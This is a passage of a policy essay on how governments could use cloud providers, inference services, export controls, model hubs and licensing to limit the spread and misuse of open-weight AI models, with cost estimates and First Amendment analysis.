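Governments could require cloud providers to check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power. The estimates below assume that each chip runs at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and costs $2 an hour.

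| Who | Added compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded laboratory | 1.2 × 10^26 | 83 million | $167 million |
| Medical firm | About 10^21 | 700 | $1,400 |
| Anonymous person | About 10^19 | 7 | $14 |

An identity check on anyone renting more than a million chip-hours would cover the laboratory but not the other two. It would add little work, since a provider already knows a customer who spends $167 million. The provider could also be required to ask for a safety evaluation before training begins. But a threshold low enough to cover the anonymous person would require checks on almost every customer, including the medical firm and students, and the anonymous person might still pass by giving a false name.

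Inference providers are better placed to refuse particular models. They could compare each model's hash with a shared list of prohibited ones, which would cost them almost nothing and expose no customer's data. Some businesses would have to give up products. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai, which commissioned an uncensored model, sells access to several such models, one for $0.20 per million input tokens. A law could reach a company like this far more easily than it could reach hobbyists.

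Many people use open-weight models through such services. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed in mid-2026 by OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers. The leading Chinese models are open-weight, which suggests that a rule on inference providers could reach much of their use. The figure excludes people who run a model on their own machines.

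Reading customers' requests is a more intrusive way to detect misuse. It could expose the medical firm's patient records, so the firm would probably rent whole machines or keep the model inside hospitals. Safety researchers would also trigger alarms, since they send harmful requests to test a model's safeguards. A provider could exempt researchers after verifying who they are and what they are testing, though those without a university or company behind them might find it hard to get verified.

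According to Just Security, requiring developers of open models to verify everyone who gets access would defeat the purpose of openness. A check on large computing contracts avoids that problem because anyone can still download the model.

### What export controls can still affect

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can still work after a developer publishes a model, but only if applied at the right stages. Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle* lists his two examples as the supply of computing power and services that help users customize models. He argues that controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles.

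One legal obstacle is that American export rules generally do not cover software and technology that is already public. Even the Biden administration's rule on exporting the weights of advanced models exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk in June 2026 that the Trump administration was not enforcing the Biden-era controls on models.

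Hosted models are much easier to control than open-weight models, which nobody can switch off for every user. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Access to Fable returned on 1 July.

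The order may also affect cloud companies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that if the department can treat remote access as an export, it could regulate many activities traditionally outside export law. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the order in court, arguing in part that the department exceeded its legal authority.

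In the invented example, Khawam's argument is strongest for a foreign version of the funded laboratory, which would need a great deal of computing power, and weaker for the anonymous person, who needs seven chip-hours and no professional help. Requiring a licence for customization services could also delay a foreign medical firm that pays an American company to fine-tune its model. Just Security adds that export controls on open models do little to prevent domestic misuse.

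Other countries can control their own models. Thorbecke reports in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing has proposed new export controls but is not blocking open models for now. Such controls could limit only future releases. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that people will find a way around any single control, and recommends combining several, including limits on access to running models.

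### Whether a licence for weights would restrict speech

A government might require a licence to publish a powerful model's weights, or order a hub to remove them. In the United States, either measure would raise a question under the First Amendment, which restricts government control of speech. The amendment does not stop Hugging Face, a private company, from applying its own rules.

Legal scholars disagree about whether weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes weights from source code because programmers use code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*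 (2025) also considers protection for weights unlikely. But an essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech", which would require the government to meet the strictest constitutional test, though its author concedes that this is contestable.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to settle the question. Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update* summarizes the dilemma Vagle describes: export control is currently the government's only realistic tool, and it has few checks. If the government won a court case over weights, it could restrict models with little oversight, but if it lost, it could be unable to regulate their release at all in the near term.

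The order to Anthropic shows why checks matter, because it came in an unpublished letter and, as National Law Review notes, nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court decision on film censorship, suggests what a better procedure might include. It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the law did not protect the film. A similar procedure for weights would let a safety researcher challenge a refusal, but a regulator would need its evidence ready before the developer's planned release.

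Vagle's approach seems sensible for removal orders too. A narrow order against a specific model, with written reasons and quick court review, would be easier to defend than a general power to remove from a hub any models that officials consider unsafe. But even quick review causes delay, and people can make many copies of the model while a court considers the case.

### Foreign hubs, file sharing and private computers

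A duty on American and European hubs would not cover every source. China bans Hugging Face, and people there already use other hubs such as ModelScope. A foreign hub that ignored a removal order could keep serving users everywhere unless governments blocked it, and people can get around blocks.

People can also send weights directly to each other. BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, lets users download pieces of a file from many other users' computers, so there is no central company to receive an order. In 2023, someone used it to leak Meta's first LLaMA model about a week after Meta offered the weights to approved researchers.

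People can avoid cloud rules by running a model on their own hardware, but this is much harder with a large model. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes. It downloads in about five minutes on a 100-megabit connection and fits on many laptops. The trillion-parameter model in the invented example would take up 500 gigabytes at the same compression. It would take about 11 hours to download and need at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run at normal speed. Most people who wanted to use it would have to rent computers or pay an inference provider. Cloud duties are therefore likely to work best for the largest models, whose hidden capabilities also cause the most concern.

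### Who becomes reachable, and whether it is worthwhile

In the invented example, the redistributor is the easiest to affect. A hub can delete the redistributor's pages and suspend its account without knowing who runs it. The hub can also delete the anonymous person's page, but that person may open another account or already have copies elsewhere. A cloud provider can identify the funded laboratory and stop its training, unless the laboratory owns its chips. Intermediaries can reach the medical firm at every point, so badly designed duties would fall most heavily on it, even though it is the least dangerous of the four.

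Determined users will keep their copies, but easy access still seems to influence how many people use a model. 10a Labs found that new applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The increase began before the surge in uncensored models and coincided with improvements to Ollama. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, appears in 499 of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. Models from another modifier, which redistributors copy far more often than average, appear in only 109. These are correlations, and other causes may have contributed, but they suggest that removing a convenient source could reduce use even if copies survived elsewhere.

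How much that helps depends on the harm. Someone who makes fake nude images of a classmate may give up if the tool is harder to find, and across thousands of such people the benefit could be large. A group planning a biological attack needs only one copy and has good reason to spend a day looking for it. The Civitai case suggests the benefit may be limited even for the first kind of harm, because users moved the banned models to another hub. Sharing lists of prohibited models would make hubs' bans more effective but would also spread mistakes, so an uploader who won an appeal at one hub would need a way to correct the list for all of them.

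The case for imposing a duty on hubs is therefore strongest for models that a law already prohibits in precise terms. Requiring a large hub to remove such models when they are reported, look for copies and offer an appeal would cost it relatively little. Duties on cloud providers should start with very large training runs and with businesses that sell access to prohibited models. For a model that could help a small group cause mass deaths, neither duty would replace testing the weights before publication.
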